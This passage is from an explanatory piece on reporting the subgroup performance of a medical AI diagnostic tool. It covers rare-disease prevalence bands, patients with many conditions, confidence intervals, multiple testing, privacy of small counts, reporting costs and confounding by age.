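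The result for the last group also depends on which patients the developers count. The system named at least one condition for 440 patients, which is 98% of the 450 it answered for, 88% of the 500 tested and 73% of the 600 eligible. Declining to answer can be right in a difficult case, but readers need to know that the system declined for 10% of the tested patients in this group, compared with only 1% of those with one condition.

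The next table covers the 500 patients with a rare disease:

| How many people have the disease | Diseases | Patients | Alarm raised | Disease named | 95% interval for disease named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 420 | 370 (88%) | 300 (71%) | 67–76% |
| 1 to 9 in a million | 35 | 50 | 22 (44%) | 12 (24%) | 14–37% |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 18 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) | 3–30% |
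| Unknown | 9 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 2–40% |
| All | 122 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 315 (63%) | 59–67% |

The 80% in the announcement mostly reflects results for the more common rare diseases, which account for 84% of the patients. The system raised an alarm for fewer than half of the other patients. The test shows that the system is much worse for the two rarest bands than for the most common one. The intervals for those two bands overlap, so the test cannot show whether the system is worse for ultra-rare diseases than for those that affect 1 to 9 people in a million.

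Suppose 40 of the 500 patients had diseases absent from the training data, and the system named the disease for three of them (8%, with an interval of 3% to 20%) and for 312 of the other 460 (68%). Unfamiliar diseases would then be a likely cause of the low scores, and more training on them might help. If the two percentages were similar, the developers would have more reason to look for missing information in the records.

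Even the full report leaves the system's sensitivity uncertain for patients with both a rare disease and at least four conditions. There were only 25 of them, and the system raised an alarm for 15 (60%). The interval runs from 41% to 77%, so the true sensitivity could be close to the overall 80% or about half of it.

A hospital could act on these results without waiting for a better system. For example, it might use the alarms only for patients with up to three conditions, and tell doctors that the absence of an alarm does little to rule out diseases rarer than 1 in 100,000.

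### Objections to reporting more groups

Testing many subgroups produces false findings. If a system works equally well in 20 groups and researchers test each one for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A developer could waste months trying to correct a weakness that does not exist, or a hospital could withhold a useful tool from a group of patients.

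Choosing a few patient groups in advance reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones, and so does publishing all the results instead of only the striking ones. Researchers can also require stronger evidence for each group. With 20 groups, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%. But this also makes real problems harder to detect, and small groups already have too few patients to detect them reliably. For safety, it is often better to publish the estimate and its interval, and to treat a worrying result as a reason to collect more data.

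Privacy is harder to protect for patients with rare diseases than for those with several conditions. If a hospital reports that its system missed the only patient with a named ultra-rare disease, neighbours or colleagues might recognise the person. Prevalence bands help because they don't name the disease. Researchers can also hide very small counts, but hiding a single count is not enough if the totals are public. In the table above, anyone could recover a hidden count of 10 patients by subtracting the other bands from 500.

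The detailed results could instead go to a regulator or an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential. The published version can still state that the test included fewer than, say, five patients from a group, which is enough to warn doctors that the system is essentially untested for that group.

Extra reporting also costs money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The letter is about regulation in general, not subgroup results. It also warns against errors "in either direction", so it is not an argument against all new requirements. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* raises a related concern, that the number of items in the STARD-AI checklist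 may put researchers off using it.

The cost of the minimum report would depend on what data developers already have. Breaking down existing results by how many conditions patients have takes little work if the records list those conditions, as they did in most of the kidney studies. Finding more patients with ultra-rare diseases and having clinicians mark every case are both expensive. A developer who cannot afford that can still report that the system is untested in those groups. Developers could reserve the more expensive work for riskier products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

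Finally, patients with many conditions tend to be older, so a difference in accuracy between groups may have nothing to do with the conditions. Suppose a system is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones, however many conditions they have. If 20% of patients with one condition are over 65, the system will be right for 86% of that group. If 80% of patients with four or more conditions are over 65, it will be right for 74% of them, and the gap of 12 percentage points will be entirely due to age.

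Developers need to know this because otherwise they might try to fix the wrong thing. They can find out by comparing patients of similar age if the test is large enough, which the NHS test was not. But a doctor deciding whether to rely on the system for a typical patient with four conditions mainly needs the 74% figure, which is correct whatever the cause. If the doctor also knows the patient's age, results broken down by both age and number of conditions would be more useful.
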